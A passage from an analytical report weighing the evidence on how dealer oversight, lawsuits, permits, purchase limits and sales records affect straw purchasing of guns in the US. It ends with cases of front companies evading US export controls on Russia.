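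The number of recently sold guns of that type linked to crime in Milwaukee fell by 96 percent. Crime guns that the store had recently sold fell by 73 percent, and new guns reaching criminals from all shops fell by 44 percent. However, the store had restricted a product, so a straw purchaser could still pass the check there but could no longer buy the gun that many end users wanted. The case is therefore better evidence for controlling what dealers sell than for making them scrutinise buyers.

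Webster thinks the store also changed how it treated buyers. In a later analysis, he found that diversion of the store's guns fell by 66 percent overall. The new sales policy covered only cheap handguns, but he found that diversion of other guns also fell, by 48 percent. Stricter staff would explain that fall, but so would straw purchasers avoiding a shop that was in the news and under investigation.

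In 2003 Congress barred ATF from publicly releasing trace data that identify the shops that sold crime guns. Soon afterwards the number of guns diverted from the store rose by 203 percent, and the number excluding cheap handguns rose by 78 percent. With the level before May 1999 set at 100, the total had earlier fallen to 34 and the number excluding cheap handguns to 52. If both increases start from those reduced levels, the total rose to 103 and the number excluding cheap handguns to about 93, which cancels most of the improvement. The total could not have risen so much faster than the number excluding cheap handguns unless the store was selling cheap handguns again.

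Webster attributes the rebound to secrecy. The timing fits, and Milwaukee's other dealers as a group had no comparable rise. The 2003 law covered them too, but none of them had been managing a reputation as the country's worst shop. Still, the evidence comes from one store and one change in the law, so a new manager or a few prolific traffickers could have produced the same pattern.

### How far to trust these results

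Stings and newspaper exposés were not assigned to cities at random, and the number of cities is small. Authorities also tend to act when a problem is at its worst, and some improvement then follows anyway. Changes in lawful sales can mislead too. *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California* reports that the number of guns police in the state recovered soon after purchase rose along with legal handgun sales over the 2010s. A drop in sales could therefore make a crackdown look effective, but it could explain the Chicago result only if sales fell there and not in the comparison cities.

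Webster led nearly all of this research, and he now testifies for a city that is suing dealers. His report for Philadelphia describes "significant citywide reductions" in Chicago and Detroit. It omits the null result in Gary and the 2006 paper's more cautious wording that the stings "may have contributed" to the decline in Detroit. Other researchers evaluated a Boston police strategy aimed at new handguns diverted from shops to the illegal market, and also concluded that focused enforcement can reduce the illegal supply.

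Comparisons between cities provide weaker evidence. Medical Xpress (2009) summarises one in which four of the five cities with the least in-state trafficking had strong dealer oversight. But four of the five also had discretionary licensing for handgun buyers, and all five were in states that regulate private sales, so the list of five can't isolate the effect of dealer oversight.

Straw purchasers can also respond by going to another shop, but a rough calculation suggests that they did not do so in Milwaukee. If the store supplied a little over half of the city's new crime guns and its own supply fell by 73 percent, the total should have fallen by about 37 to 44 percent without any buyers moving to other shops. It fell by 44 percent. Perhaps few rival dealers were as accommodating. Webster's report cites a small Baltimore survey in which nearly a third of people active in the underground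 gun market knew of shops where certain employees would allow straw purchases or sell off the books. If buyers rely on particular shops, closing off those shops makes straw purchasing harder.

The studies in Chicago and Milwaukee count only guns that police recovered within a year of sale, so their figures would not show a switch to stolen or second-hand guns. There is fairly good evidence that pressure on dealers reduces the diversion of new guns, at least for a few years, but it is much less clear whether this leaves fewer criminals armed.

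### Corrupt dealers and careless ones

Corrupt dealers figured in almost 9 percent of trafficking investigations in ATF's 2000 report but under 2 percent in its later one, which might be a sign that pressure worked. ATF suggests that the share may have fallen because it screened applicants or regulated dealers better, or because dealers improved their own practices, but it warns that the two reports used different methods. The small share also suits the industry defendants in Gary's lawsuit, who have argued from the start that criminals who misuse the sales process are to blame.

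The category leaves out careless dealers, though. When a dealer ignores obvious signs, the case is recorded as straw purchasing, as the Mississippi shop's presumably would be. The share of cases can also differ from the share of guns. In the 2000 report, corrupt dealers accounted for nearly half of the trafficked guns, because a dealer can divert far more than any customer. The fall probably does reflect fewer openly criminal dealers, but it provides very little evidence about whether dealers became less careless.

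### Suing dealers and manufacturers

Lawsuits became much harder in 2005, when Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act. It shields dealers and manufacturers from most civil claims over crimes that other people commit with their guns. The main exception relevant to straw purchases applies when the company knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns and the violation caused the harm. This exception can cover a dealer who knows that a customer is lying on the federal form. In 2015 a Milwaukee jury ordered Badger Guns to pay nearly $6 million to two police officers shot with a pistol that a straw purchaser had bought there.

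Manufacturers are harder to hold liable than dealers. Mexico sued several American gun makers, alleging that they knowingly supplied dealers who sold to straw purchasers for the drug cartels. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), a unanimous Supreme Court held that the shield law blocked the suit. Kagan, writing for the Court, accepted that such sales happen and that the makers may know it. But she found that Mexico had not identified specific illegal sales that the makers assisted, and that a manufacturer does not become an accomplice merely by failing to police independent dealers. The decision protects companies that supply dealers, but largely doesn't affect claims against the dealer who made the sale.

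Chicago's case against Westforth Sports, a shop in Gary, is of that second kind. Researchers had linked the shop to just over 850 guns that Chicago police recovered between 2009 and 2016, which made it the city's third-largest source. Prosecutors indicted at least 53 people over guns they bought there between 2011 and 2021. One of them, Darryl Ivery Jr., spent more than $10,000 on 19 guns in six months, often paying cash for several at once. When the city's lawyers asked about Ivery's purchases, the owner, Earl Westforth, said under oath that "maybe the guy just likes guns."

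The shop kept no reliable record of suspicious customers. According to ProPublica, staff left notes by the till and sometimes threw them out at the end of the day. When ATF asked who had bought a gun found at a crime scene, staff usually answered from memory, and the buyer could still purchase more guns after the trace. A 2012 inspection found that after one customer failed the background check, the shop had let his companion buy the gun for him.

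In its *Petition for Leave to Appeal* (2025), Westforth Sports argued that it sold to buyers with valid Indiana identification and that other people then took the guns to Chicago. This accurately describes straw purchasing, and it also shows why the owner's one concession was weak. After Chicago sued in 2021, he stopped selling to Illinois residents. A straw purchaser with an Indiana licence could still buy guns there, because the new policy was another check on the person at the counter.

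An Illinois judge dismissed the case in May 2023, ruling that the shop could not be sued there, and Westforth closed the business that year. The Illinois Appellate Court revived the suit in March 2025. In *City of Chicago v. Westforth Sports, Inc* (2025), Justice Hyman wrote that a dealer becomes an accomplice if he has "actual or constructive knowledge" of a straw purchase, meaning that he knew or should have known about it. Everytown Law's *Chicago Sues Westforth Sports for Selling Hundreds of Guns to Straw Purchasers*, written by the city's co-counsel, reports that the US Supreme Court declined to hear the shop's appeal on May 4, 2026. The City of Chicago's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) stresses that the Illinois ruling concerned only where the city could sue, so five years after the complaint, no court had decided whether the shop was liable.

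Gary had also sued Westforth in 1999, and the two sides settled in 2008 on undisclosed terms. The shop remained one of Chicago's main sources of crime guns for the next eight years. New York's settlements, with a monitor and required sales practices, had a much better result. A lawsuit that ends in a payment or a promise may change little afterward. In 2024 Indiana's legislature gave the state attorney general the sole right to bring such suits and made the law retroactive to three days before Gary had filed, which threatened to end what remained of the city's case against the industry.

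### The threat to the licence

ATF can act against dealers without a lawsuit, but it rarely revoked the licences of the shops that Chicago complained about. The Trace (2022), a news site that covers guns, and USA Today obtained inspection records for 13 of them. Inspectors had found more than 120 violations, and only one shop had none. At Westforth, inspectors recommended revoking the licence in both 2011 and 2012, but senior officials chose a warning each time. One of the two Philadelphia shops, Delia's, received a fine and a temporary suspension after a 2016 inspection found that it had knowingly made a straw sale. It then sold guns to at least 19 people whom prosecutors later charged as straw purchasers.

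In 2021 the Biden administration told ATF to start proceedings to revoke a dealer's license after a single serious violation, such as skipping a background check, falsifying records or failing to answer a trace request. Everytown credits the policy with closing hundreds of dealers and notes that gun violence fell sharply in the same years. But violence had spiked during the pandemic and could have fallen for many other reasons. Nobody appears to have measured the policy's effect on straw purchases. Most of the listed violations concern checks and paperwork, and a dealer can follow those rules and still sell repeatedly to straw purchasers.

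The Trump administration repealed the policy in April 2025. According to Everytown, it also proposed a large cut to ATF's budget and moved agents to immigration work, which would make inspections rarer still. In 2026, ATF proposed a stricter legal standard for revoking licences. It may revoke a licence only for a "willful" violation, and federal appeals courts have generally held that a violation is willful if the dealer knew the rules and was plainly indifferent to them. ATF's *Defining “Willfully” for Firearms Violations* (2026) would require actual knowledge that the conduct was unlawful. Public comment on the proposal closed in August. ATF argues that Congress used the same word for crimes and for revocations and must have meant the same thing by it. It also says the old policy put dealers at risk of losing their livelihoods over clerical mistakes.

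That worry is reasonable, since the rules are long and technical and a busy shop will make errors. But a standard of actual knowledge also gives dealers a reason to avoid learning about their customers. A dealer who keeps a list of suspicious customers and records which of them bought guns that police later traced creates evidence that could be used against him if he sells to one of them again. His knowledge would be harder to prove if he answered traces from memory and threw his notes away. The proposal does say that deliberately avoiding the truth can count as willful, so the effect on dealers would depend largely on how often ATF could prove deliberate avoidance.

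## Do permits, purchase limits and sales records reduce straw purchasing?

A state that doesn't want to rely on gun dealers' judgement can make buyers get a permit from the police, cap the number of guns a person may buy in a month, or require records that lead police back to the buyer. A straw purchaser has a clean record and can comply with all three, so these controls don't screen him out. They can only change the values in the cost condition, F > p × L + c.

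A permit mainly raises c, the time and effort of the purchase. Maryland has required one for handguns since October 2013. Applicants must give the state police their fingerprints, pass a background check and, in most cases, take a four-hour safety course. Suppose this costs a straw purchaser $200 in fees and time (an invented figure). In the earlier example, his minimum fee rises from $250 to $450, so a customer who would pay at most $400 can no longer hire him. He may also think p is higher once the police have his fingerprints. But if one permit covers many purchases, it adds only $10 per gun for someone who buys twenty. Permits should therefore deter people doing a single favour more than they deter a trafficking ring's regular buyers.

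These laws usually cover private sales too, which complicates the evidence. A prohibited person who can no longer buy a used handgun from a stranger without a permit has more reason to hire a straw purchaser, and may pay more for one.

### Missouri and Connecticut

Missouri required a sheriff's permit to buy a handgun from 1921 until August 2007. In ATF's trace data, the share of the state's crime guns that dealers had first sold in Missouri rose from 56.4 percent in 2006 to 71.8 percent in 2012. One would expect this rise if the permit had made local guns hard to divert and traffickers had been bringing guns in from other states.

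Li, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Examining a Hypothesized Causal Chain for the Effects of the 2007 Repeal*, tested this by comparing Missouri with eight states that had resembled it in poverty, burglary, policing, gun laws and other respects. Their method, difference-in-differences, treats any change in Missouri beyond that in the other states as the effect of the repeal. The share of crime guns that police recovered within a year of purchase rose 10 percentage points more in Missouri than in the other states, both up to 2013 and up to 2019. The in-state share rose 11 points more up to 2013 (95 percent confidence interval 1 to 21), but up to 2019 the estimate was only 5 points (interval −6 to 16).

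The weaker long-run result comes from a sudden, lasting drop in the in-state share in 2014, the year of the police shooting in Ferguson. Li and colleagues suspect that a major police department stopped sending guns to ATF for tracing. However, *The Initial Impact of Maryland's Firearm Safety Act of 2013* (Crifasi, Buggs and colleagues, 2017) reports that Missouri's in-state share was 74 percent in 2014, higher than in 2012, so the two teams must have calculated the share differently.

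Difference-in-differences assumes that Missouri would have changed as the other states did if it had kept the permit. Researchers normally check that the states followed similar trends for several years beforehand, but Li and colleagues had trace data for only one year before the repeal. If 2006 was unusual in Missouri, every estimate is biased. Missouri also widened its self-defence law in 2007, though that seems more likely to affect shootings than where people buy guns. A more serious problem is that ending the permit probably increased lawful handgun sales, which by itself would raise the share of new guns among crime guns. The data also don't separate guns found with the original buyer from guns found with someone else. The repeal is still the most plausible explanation for the 10-point increase, but straw purchasers may account for only part of it.

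Most other studies of the repeal measure deaths. Webster's original analysis in 2014 put the rise in gun homicide at 23 percent. *Bracketing in the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design* (Hasegawa, Webster and Small, 2019) compared Missouri separately with states that had started with higher and with lower gun homicide rates, because national trends might affect violent states more than peaceful ones. It found increases of 17 and 27 percent. Other studies compare Missouri with a "synthetic" Missouri, a weighted mix of other states whose past death rates match Missouri's. According to the review *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, this method gives a 47 percent increase. All of these estimates show an increase, but its size depends heavily on which states Missouri is compared with.

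The same review estimates that gun homicide in Connecticut fell by 28 to 40 percent after the state introduced permits in 1995. Connecticut began requiring background checks for all handgun sales at the same time, so the fall can't be attributed to permits alone. All the evidence in the synthetic-control studies of permits comes from these two states. The Trace (2024) reports that RAND, a research organisation that grades the evidence on gun laws, found limited evidence that licensing may reduce mass shootings.

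### Baltimore after 2013

The closest study of straw purchasing, by Crifasi, Buggs and colleagues, used Baltimore police trace records for individual guns. They counted handguns sold in Maryland that police recovered within a year of sale from someone other than the buyer. After the permit law took effect, that number fell by 82 percent (confidence interval 40 to 95 percent).

They also surveyed 195 men on parole or probation in the city, who might need a straw purchaser to get a gun. Thirty-four percent said the new law had affected people's willingness to buy a gun for them, and some explained that a buyer now needed a permit. Fifty-five percent said the law had made no difference. Testimony from straw purchasers' customers is rare, and these answers suggest that the permit deterred some straw purchasers but not most.

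The 82 percent figure probably overestimates the lasting effect. The raw numbers are small, falling from about two guns a month to fewer than one. Buyers also rushed to beat the deadline, which pushed up both sales and diverted guns in the months just before the law. The monthly average for all Maryland handguns recovered within a year of sale, including those found with the buyer, fell from 6.0 to 2.6 in the law's first year, then rose to 4.3 in the second. The true rebound was probably larger, because the data end in September 2015 and police had less time to find the guns sold in that second year.

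The law also tightened the supervision of dealers and required owners to report stolen guns within 72 hours, so the permit may not account for all of the improvement. The study had no comparison city, because federal restrictions keep such detailed trace data from researchers. Everytown helped fund it. At state level, though, the share of crime guns sold in-state within the previous year fell by 30 percent in Maryland after 2013, but only levelled off in Pennsylvania and Virginia, which had not changed their laws.

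### One handgun a month

A purchase limit targets the bulk buyers whom a cheap permit barely affects. *State Gun Policy and Cross-State Externalities* (Knight 2011) cites a trafficker who bought guns in Virginia for $150 to $200 and resold them in New York for $500 to $600. If a trip costs him $400 (an invented figure), that adds $20 to each gun when he carries twenty, but it wipes out most or all of his profit if a limit means he can carry only one. He can recruit more straw purchasers, but he has to pay each of them, and each might talk to the police. A limit therefore raises both c and p per gun for large operations. It hardly affects people who buy only a few guns, such as the wife in Toledo, who bought her two about a month apart.

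Virginia began limiting buyers to one handgun a month in July 1993. In *Effects of limiting handgun purchases on interstate transfer of firearms*, Weil and Knox (1996) measured Virginia's share of the guns that police had traced to dealers in the Southeast. Among guns recovered in New York, New Jersey and three New England states, that share was 34.8 percent for guns bought before the law and 15.5 percent for guns bought after it. Among guns recovered anywhere in the country, it fell from 27 to 19 percent.

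The National Rifle Association (NRA) objected when the state reviewed the law. The Virginia State Crime Commission's *Study on Virginia's Law on Handgun Purchase Limits* (1996) records the NRA researcher's argument that ATF chose which guns to trace and had turned its attention away from Virginia. He presented no data for this, and it is unlikely to explain so large a change, because police who trace a gun found in New York generally don't yet know where it came from. He also pointed out, more persuasively, that nobody had checked whether the traced guns came from multiple sales, and that Virginia had also changed its rules on background checks and buyer identification.

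Multiple purchases made up only 6 percent of Virginia's handgun sales in 1990 and 1991, so the limit inconvenienced few lawful buyers. Those who wanted more could apply for an exemption, and the police refused 67 of 830 applications in the first two years. The limit did less to reduce short-distance trafficking, since a trafficker who lives nearby can buy one gun at a time. After it took effect, the Virginia counties next to Washington still supplied 29.6 percent of the guns flowing into the capital, more than any other source the Commission named.

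South Carolina had introduced a similar limit in the 1970s. Its share of the guns traced from New York City fell from as much as 39 percent to 3 percent by 1992, although much else changed over those years. *Policies to Prevent Illegal Acquisition of Firearms* (Crifasi, McCourt and colleagues, 2019) cites Baltimore research on handguns sold in the 1990s, which found that guns from multiple sales were about 23 percent more likely than others to turn up with someone other than the buyer. This modest difference suggests that a limit can stop only a modest part of all diversion.

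According to Giffords, five states had monthly limits on gun purchases by early 2025: California, Connecticut, Maryland, New Jersey and Virginia. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, then struck down California's limit in *Nguyen v. Bonta*. Snell & Wilmer's *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down California's One-Gun-a-Month Law* (2025) explains that the court treated the limit as a "meaningful constraint" on the right to acquire guns. Under the Supreme Court's current test, California therefore had to show a historical tradition of similar laws. ABA Journal's *California's 1-gun-per-month law has no 'historical twin' or even cousin* reports that the judges doubted anyone would accept a limit of "one protest a month." California did not ask for a rehearing, and the Firearms Policy Coalition (2025), one of the groups behind the case, announced in August that the judgment was final. The ruling does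 not bind the courts that cover the other four states. Reason (2025) cites a scholar who thinks it leaves room for permits and perhaps for a higher monthly limit.

### Records

Sales records raise p because they give police a name to start from, but the effect is limited. *A Comparative Analysis of Crime Guns* (2017), which compares New Orleans, Chicago and Prince George's County, Maryland, estimates that police recover a gun in fewer than a quarter of gun crimes and that about two-thirds of traces succeed. Together, these estimates imply that traces lead police to the first buyer in at most one gun crime in six. In about 85 percent of successful traces, the first buyer was not the person who had the gun, and detectives still have to prove that the buyer bought it for someone else.

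Dealers must also tell ATF when one customer buys two or more handguns within five business days. This can expose a straw purchaser before any of the guns is linked to a crime, but he can avoid being reported by buying one gun from each of several dealers. California closes that gap by requiring dealers to report every sale to the authorities.

Federal records normally stop at the first sale. Massachusetts requires owners to report every transfer to the state police, while neighbouring New Hampshire does not regulate such sales, as the National Academies note. In Boston, the median time between a gun's last recorded transfer and its recovery was 4.6 years. The national average from first retail sale to recovery was about 10.5 years in 2015, so a record of the last transfer gives detectives a much more recent lead. But most of the Massachusetts transfer data were missing or wrong, according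 to the 2019 review. Someone who knowingly passes a gun to a prohibited person is also unlikely to report the transfer.

Gun dealers must currently keep sales records indefinitely, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *ATF Announces Historic Firearms Regulatory Reform Package Emphasizing Modernization and Burden Reduction* (2026). In April 2026, ATF proposed letting them discard old records. It is weighing a limit of 20 or 30 years, with shorter periods for some records, including those from incomplete sales. The 20- or 30-year limit would matter little for straw purchasing, because most federal crimes must be prosecuted within five years, so a twenty-year-old form would rarely help convict the buyer. It could still help police trace an old gun in a murder case. Records of incomplete sales may be more useful against straw purchasers, because they can show that someone tried one shop,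 backed out and went to another.

The proposal to let dealers sell without seeing the buyer in person would lower c as well as p. Dealers can currently do this only for buyers exempt from the federal background check, such as holders of a qualifying state permit. The Congressional Research Service reports ATF's estimate that the change would save 3.28 million buyers about 4 million hours and $103.7 million a year, or about 73 minutes and $32 per buyer. A straw purchaser would save the same, which would reduce the $50 of effort in the earlier example to $18.

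A separate Postal Service proposal would let private owners mail handguns, which only licensed businesses may do now. Federal law doesn't require a private seller to run a background check, so a handgun could reach a buyer's home with no check and no dealer's record of the transfer.

### Where else the guns come from

Any of these controls may simply send traffickers to another state. In Knight's model, a trafficker's gain from supplying a gun to state d from state s is

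V = a + bP − gr − h + e,

where P is the street price in d, r is the strictness of the law in s, h is the cost of the journey, and e covers the trafficker's own circumstances. The constants a, b and g set the general level of profit and how strongly traffickers respond to prices and laws. Each source state gets a weight, exp(a + bP − gr − h), and not trafficking gets a weight of 1. The chance that a trafficker chooses an option is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

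An example with invented numbers illustrates this for Virginia. Virginia has a weight of 4, Georgia 3, all other states combined 2, and staying out of the business 1. Of 100 potential traffickers who each supply one gun, 40 buy in Virginia, 30 in Georgia and 20 elsewhere, and 10 stay out. If a purchase limit halves Virginia's weight and prices stay the same, the numbers become 25 in Virginia, 37.5 in Georgia, 25 elsewhere and 12.5 staying out. Virginia's share of the trafficked guns drops from 44 to 29 percent, but the total falls by less than 3 percent.

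So Weil and Knox's result is compatible with almost no reduction in supply. Weil told the Roanoke Times (*Va. Handguns Staying Home*) that traffickers were having to go to their "next best source". The Virginia State Crime Commission reported that multiple purchases had increased in Georgia, which became the leading source in the Southeast. The next best source should cost traffickers more, or they would have used it already, but nobody measured how much more.

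Knight tested the model on ATF's 2009 gun traces, scoring each state on ten laws against trafficking. Guns tended to flow from states with weak laws to states with strict ones, especially between neighbours. His proxy for gun possession by criminals was also higher in states whose neighbours had weak laws. This suggests that the source state's laws affect how many criminals are armed, as well as where their guns come from. However, neighbouring states share many other things that could affect both.

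*Interstate Highway Connections and Traced Gun Transfers* (Roberts, Hoofnagle and colleagues, 2024) counts 526,801 crime guns traced across state lines between 2010 and 2019. Relative to population, Maryland and Illinois, which both require permits, received the most. In Baltimore, the out-of-state share of crime handguns rose from 55 percent in 2012 to 64 percent in 2015, but the law's estimated effect on out-of-state guns was not statistically significant.

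This movement of guns between states distorts evaluations in two directions. *Spillovers and Effect Attenuation in Firearm Policy Research in the United States* (Kennedy-Shaffer and Kennedy, 2025) points out that guns from neighbouring states with lax laws weaken the effect of a state's own law, so the same law might save more lives if every state adopted it. Studies that measure where guns come from can instead overstate a law's effect. Missouri's in-state share would have risen even if traffickers had merely replaced guns from other states with local ones.

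There is less evidence that criminals switch to theft. If they did, thefts should have fallen in Missouri once guns became easier to buy, but the Center for American Progress (2021) found in FBI data that the average yearly value of guns reported stolen rose by 38 percent after the repeal. The Center, which favours stricter gun laws, suggests that there were more handguns to steal because more people owned them. Some of the reports may also be straw purchasers' alibis, a possibility that the Los Angeles letters raised. In South Carolina and Virginia, handgun thefts followed similar trends from 1972 to 1991, although only South Carolina had a purchase limit.

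Home-made guns are harder to assess. Kits without serial numbers, known as ghost guns, let people avoid the dealer, and police can't trace the finished gun to a buyer. If criminals switch from straw-bought pistols to kits, trace data will show less diversion even though just as many criminals are armed. Federal rules now cover many of these kits, and the Supreme Court has upheld the rules. Kennedy-Shaffer and Kennedy think the problem may have declined since.

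### Evidence on diversion and evidence on deaths

The best evidence on straw purchasing itself concerns permits, and it comes mainly from Baltimore and to a lesser extent from Missouri. The Connecticut studies measure only deaths, which are a poor guide to diversion. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* reports that gun suicides fell by 15 to 28 percent after Connecticut introduced permits and rose by 16 to 24 percent after Missouri dropped them. Few people who shoot themselves needed a straw purchaser, so permits must also affect ordinary buying. Some of the change in homicides may also come from this effect on ordinary buying.

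*A Comparative Analysis of Crime Guns* tried to identify probable straw purchasers directly. It found the highest share in Louisiana, which had the weakest laws of the three states, and describes this result as surprising. The finding fits the idea that strict laws suppress straw purchasing, but the paper treats its measure as too rough to settle the matter.

The evidence for purchase limits is about where traffickers buy guns. It probably reflects a drop in bulk straw purchases in Virginia, but it can't establish whether fewer criminals got guns. There is no good estimate of how sales records affect diversion or deaths, because every licensed dealer in the country has to keep them and researchers therefore can't compare states with and without them.

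## How do front companies get past export controls on named buyers?

Unlike a barred gun buyer, who needs someone else with a clean record to make the purchase, the people behind a barred foreign company can simply register a new company. Export controls on named buyers therefore have to deal with companies that did not exist when officials drew up the list.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes several lists of restricted parties. The most important here is the Entity List, which began in 1997 to curb the spread of nuclear weapons. Under the rules in the Federal Register (2025), officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments, and sometimes the Treasury, add a company by majority vote if "specific and articulable facts" suggest that it threatens US security or foreign policy. They can remove it only by a unanimous vote. Exporters need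 a licence to sell a listed company the goods its entry covers, and BIS generally presumes that it will refuse one (BIS, 2025).

Officials can take a long time to list a company they already suspect. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, cites reports that the Commerce Department stalled for months on listing Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying US AI computing power to Chinese customers. The department listed the firm in November.

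BIS tries to fill the gap with letters to individual companies (BIS, 2024). In March 2024 it began sending out the names of foreign suppliers that, according to commercial trade data, were diverting important components to Russia. A "red flag" letter warns a company that one of its customers may have illegally passed on the type of item that customer buys. An "is informed" letter imposes a licence requirement on the recipient. *Russia Diversion Risk* (Goren and Connell, 2024) describes a further requirement to screen Hong Kong addresses as well as names. Screening addresses can catch a company formed after the list was drawn up if it uses the same office-services firm as earlier front companies.

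### Warning signs and "high probability"

Exporters also have duties when a customer is not on any list. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, an exporter who sees nothing odd may rely on what the customer says and has no general duty to "go behind" it. An exporter who sees warning signs, which BIS calls red flags, can no longer simply rely on the customer's word. Examples include a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, a buyer who declines routine installation, and a freight company named as the final destination. Some red flags are aimed at firms that replace a listed company, such as a new customer whose managers overlap with those of a listed company, or one that wants a part designed for a former customer that is now listed.

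An exporter who notices a red flag must ask about it. If the answers don't explain it, he should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, for example in a licence application. BIS also tells companies not to "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff to stop customers from discussing the real end use, and it usually treats such a policy as a reason for a heavier penalty. Throwing away notes on suspicious customers may make a gun dealer's knowledge harder to prove, but it would be a considerable risk for an exporter.

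The risk comes from the export regulations' definition of knowledge, which since 1996 has included "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true. Officials can infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids them. Carlson and Huneke, in *How Not to Stand Out Like a Sore Thumb (Part 2)*, point out that US law on bribing foreign officials has used the same standard since 1988. In one bribery case, the evidence of high probability was that the defendant knew corruption was pervasive in the country, knew of press reports about his business partner, and had put shell companies between them.

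An example with invented numbers shows how such facts add up. Suppose 2 percent of orders for a certain chip from a certain country are really for Russia. A particular warning sign appears in 60 percent of those orders and 5 percent of honest ones. An order with that sign has a chance of being diverted of

(0.02 × 0.60) / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 20 percent.

A second, independent sign of the same strength raises the chance to about 75 percent. But if 20 percent of the country's orders are for Russia to begin with, one sign is enough to reach 75 percent. So an exporter who has read that diversion is common on a trade route may "know" something about an order that he would not have known about an identical order a year earlier.

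BIS has never set a numerical threshold for "high probability". In *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004), it proposed replacing the phrase with "more likely than not", meaning anything over 50 percent, but its 2024 guidance still uses the old wording. Without a precise threshold, companies can't easily tell when they have asked enough questions, though having one might encourage them to stop asking when their suspicion is just below it.

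The standard seems to have mattered little until recently. Bloomberg Law's *Export Controls 'Loopholes' Are a Risky Path for Trade Compliance* (2024), by the same Michael Huneke, describes a $5.8 million settlement in August 2024 over goods that would not normally need a licence. BIS relied on the company's awareness of a high probability that the goods were for drones. Huneke argues that forms filled in by customers are not enough to catch people with a strong financial reason to lie. He is a lawyer who advises companies on compliance, so he benefits if they worry about this, but his point about forms is hard to dispute. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Could Soon Make More Use of High-Probability Knowledge Standard, Advisers Say* (July 2025) reported that a lawyer and a consultant saw a new case against a semiconductor firm as a sign that more such cases would follow.

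### What a new firm in a third country changes

Suppose a US manufacturer sells to a trading company in a country with no special restrictions. The trading company is new, so it isn't on any list. It pays for the goods, and they are shipped to its country. It then sells them to another firm, which sends them to the barred user. US export rules cover the later transfers too, but the manufacturer sees only the first sale, and the later ones happen abroad between companies that have no reason to report them.

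Each firm in the chain can also offer an innocent explanation. Trading companies resell goods as their business, and many honest ones are small and recently founded. The exporter can tell that a customer is new, but not whether it was created to hide the real buyer.

In two of the best-documented cases, the goods passed through an intermediary in the United States before reaching any foreign firm. The cases differ in who lied to whom.

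### Eleview: the exporter lied

Eleview International was a freight forwarder in Virginia, a business that collects packages from other companies and ships them abroad. Its website let customers in Russia order from US retailers. The retailers sent the goods to Eleview's warehouse, so their deliveries stayed within the United States.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and the US tightened its controls, Eleview began sending goods to supposed end users in three other countries. The Justice Department's *Virginia company, owner, and senior employee sentenced* describes the routes, and DLA Piper's *Eleview settlement highlights US enforcement of export control rules on Russia* (2025) gives the values.

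| Declared destination | Shipments | Approximate value | Declared recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 23 | $1.3 million | A locomotive company, receiving telecommunications equipment |
| Finland | 83 | $3.4 million | A freight forwarder that fed goods into the Russian postal system |
| Kazakhstan | 52 | $1.5 million | A shipping company that advertised delivery to Russia |

For the 52 Kazakh shipments, Eleview named Kazakhstan as the final destination and the shipping company as the final recipient, although it knew the goods were going to Russia. On the Finnish route, for which DLA Piper counts 82 shipments, staff put Russian postal tracking numbers on the packages and hid the numbers under the pallet coverings.

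An honest exporter could have spotted all three routes from BIS's list of red flags. A locomotive company placing a large order for telecommunications equipment is similar to the bakery ordering lasers, and the other two recipients moved goods for other people. But the company responsible for noticing these signs was arranging the diversion. It lied to other freight forwarders and to the government, and gave BIS agents false end-use certificates. The nearest equivalent in gun law is a corrupt dealer, and a better background check would not stop one either.

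BIS agents contacted Eleview about the new restrictions in March 2022, but the scheme continued until June 2023. This one case can't show how many other businesses such warnings deter.

Eleview and two of its executives pleaded guilty in October 2025. The company's fine was $125,000, about 2 percent of the value of the goods. It was reduced from $600,000 because the company could not pay more. A company's loss if caught, L in the cost condition, can't be much larger than what it owns. The people behind the company have more to lose. The owner, Oleg Nayandin, received three years in prison, and his employee Vitaliy Borisenko received one.

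The shipments averaged about $39,000, and a disposable front company can add little to that. Suppose one costs $10,000 to set up abroad (an invented figure). If it handles 50 shipments before BIS lists it, it adds $200 to the cost of each, or about half a percent of the value of the goods. If BIS listed it ten times faster, after five shipments, it would add $2,000 to each, or about 5 percent, which a buyer who badly wants the goods could still afford.

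### Serniya: the customer lied

Serniya Engineering was a Moscow machinery wholesaler that, according to BIS, led a procurement network for Russia's intelligence services. BIS put it on the Entity List in March 2022. That December, BIS suspended the export privileges of three people and two New York companies accused of buying for the network, and prosecutors charged seven people. Export Compliance Daily's *US Suspends Export Privileges of People Indicted in Russian Sanctions Evasion Scheme* summarises the allegations.

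Boris Livshits allegedly dealt with US manufacturers and distributors under a false name and through the two New York companies, both shells he had created. He is said to have misled these sellers about what the goods were for, who was involved and who the end user was, as a straw purchaser deceives an honest gun dealer. Serniya was on the list, but a seller who checked it would have looked up the name of a small New York company instead.

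The allegations also show how the controls made buying and shipping harder for the network. When a Russian physics institute wanted 45 advanced semiconductors in 2019, Livshits advised buying them five to ten at a time, which would take five to nine orders instead of one. In 2022 a Hong Kong freight forwarder refused to ship a $14,000 spectrum analyser to Russia because of the sanctions, so the network got it there through New Hampshire and Hamburg. Another instrument, bought in April for $25,000, left for Hamburg in May with a declared value of about a tenth of its price, just low enough to avoid an export filing.

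The Hong Kong forwarder did what the rules require of a gatekeeper, and its refusal raised c, the time and effort the network needed. But the network needed only one willing shipper, and nothing in the account suggests that the refusal made the next shipper more suspicious. BIS's letters are partly meant to solve this problem by passing one company's suspicions on to others.

These are accusations, and Livshits was still at large when officials announced them. The Justice Department's *New York Man and Canadian National Plead Guilty* reports that Nikolay Goltsev and Salimdzhon Nasriddinov pleaded guilty over a similar scheme to supply sanctioned Russian companies with the kinds of electronics used in missiles and drones.

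### How much still reached Russia?

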